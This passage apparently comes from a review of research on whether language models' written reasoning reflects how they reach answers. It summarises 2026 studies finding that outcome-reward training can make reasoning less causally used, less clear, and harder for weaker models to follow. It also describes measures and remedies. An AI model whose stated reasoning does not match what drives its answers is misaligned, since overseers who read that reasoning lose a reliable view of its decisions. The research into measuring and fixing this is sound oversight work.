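How easy an explanation is to follow may not indicate whether it reflects how the model reached its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured two related properties separately in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 kinds of problem, rewarding only correct answers.

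To see whether the model used its reasoning, they cut the text off after each token and measured how much the probability of the final answer differed from its value after the full reasoning. The score is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same. If the answer's probability is 0.9 throughout, the score is 0. If it is 0.1 for the first half of the reasoning and 0.9 for the second, the score is 0.18 with natural logarithms.

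To test whether the reasoning was clear and complete, they removed the answer from it and gave the rest to another model. The reasoning passed if that model reached the same answer with and without seeing the original question. A passage that only says "apply each operation in turn" would fail, even though it is grammatical.

After training, the model used its reasoning less on 19 of the 40 kinds of problem and wrote it less clearly on 17. Use and clarity both improved reliably only where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. On many of the other problems, the model could learn the task about as well without writing any reasoning, so the reward did not favor useful reasoning. Fine-tuning on a few good examples beforehand raised both scores. Adding the two measures to the reward also raised them and left accuracy unchanged.

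Yu and colleagues found that when the reasoning on a problem was unclear before training, it usually stayed unclear afterwards, with a correlation of 0.62. This suggests a further limit of the KL term, since a strong penalty would keep the policy close to that unclear starting point and would not favor reasoning that the model really uses.

Reasoning can also become harder for other models to follow even when it contains no gibberish. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,000 reasoning texts from 12 models and gave parts of them to weaker models, which tried to finish the tasks. Texts from the most accurate models and the most concise models helped the weaker models least. A strong model can leave out steps that a weaker model needs. The open-source reward models that Roytburg and colleagues tested did not reliably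 favour the more helpful texts, so adding one to training might not correct the problem.

A similar pattern appears in the text that models write for users. Clark and colleagues also looked for features that slow human readers down, such as rare word combinations and long strings of nouns. They translated the models' sentences into Japanese and back to get paraphrases. For most recent models, the original sentences had more of these features than the paraphrases. Translation tends to replace rare wording with common wording, but it changed the output of older Llama models very little, so this tendency does not explain the whole difference.

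In the Olmo family of open models, the difference grew from the base model to the instruction-tuned model and again to the reasoning model. This fits the idea that training for correct answers makes language denser, but the three models differ in much more than their KL terms. The trend can also reverse, as Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features.
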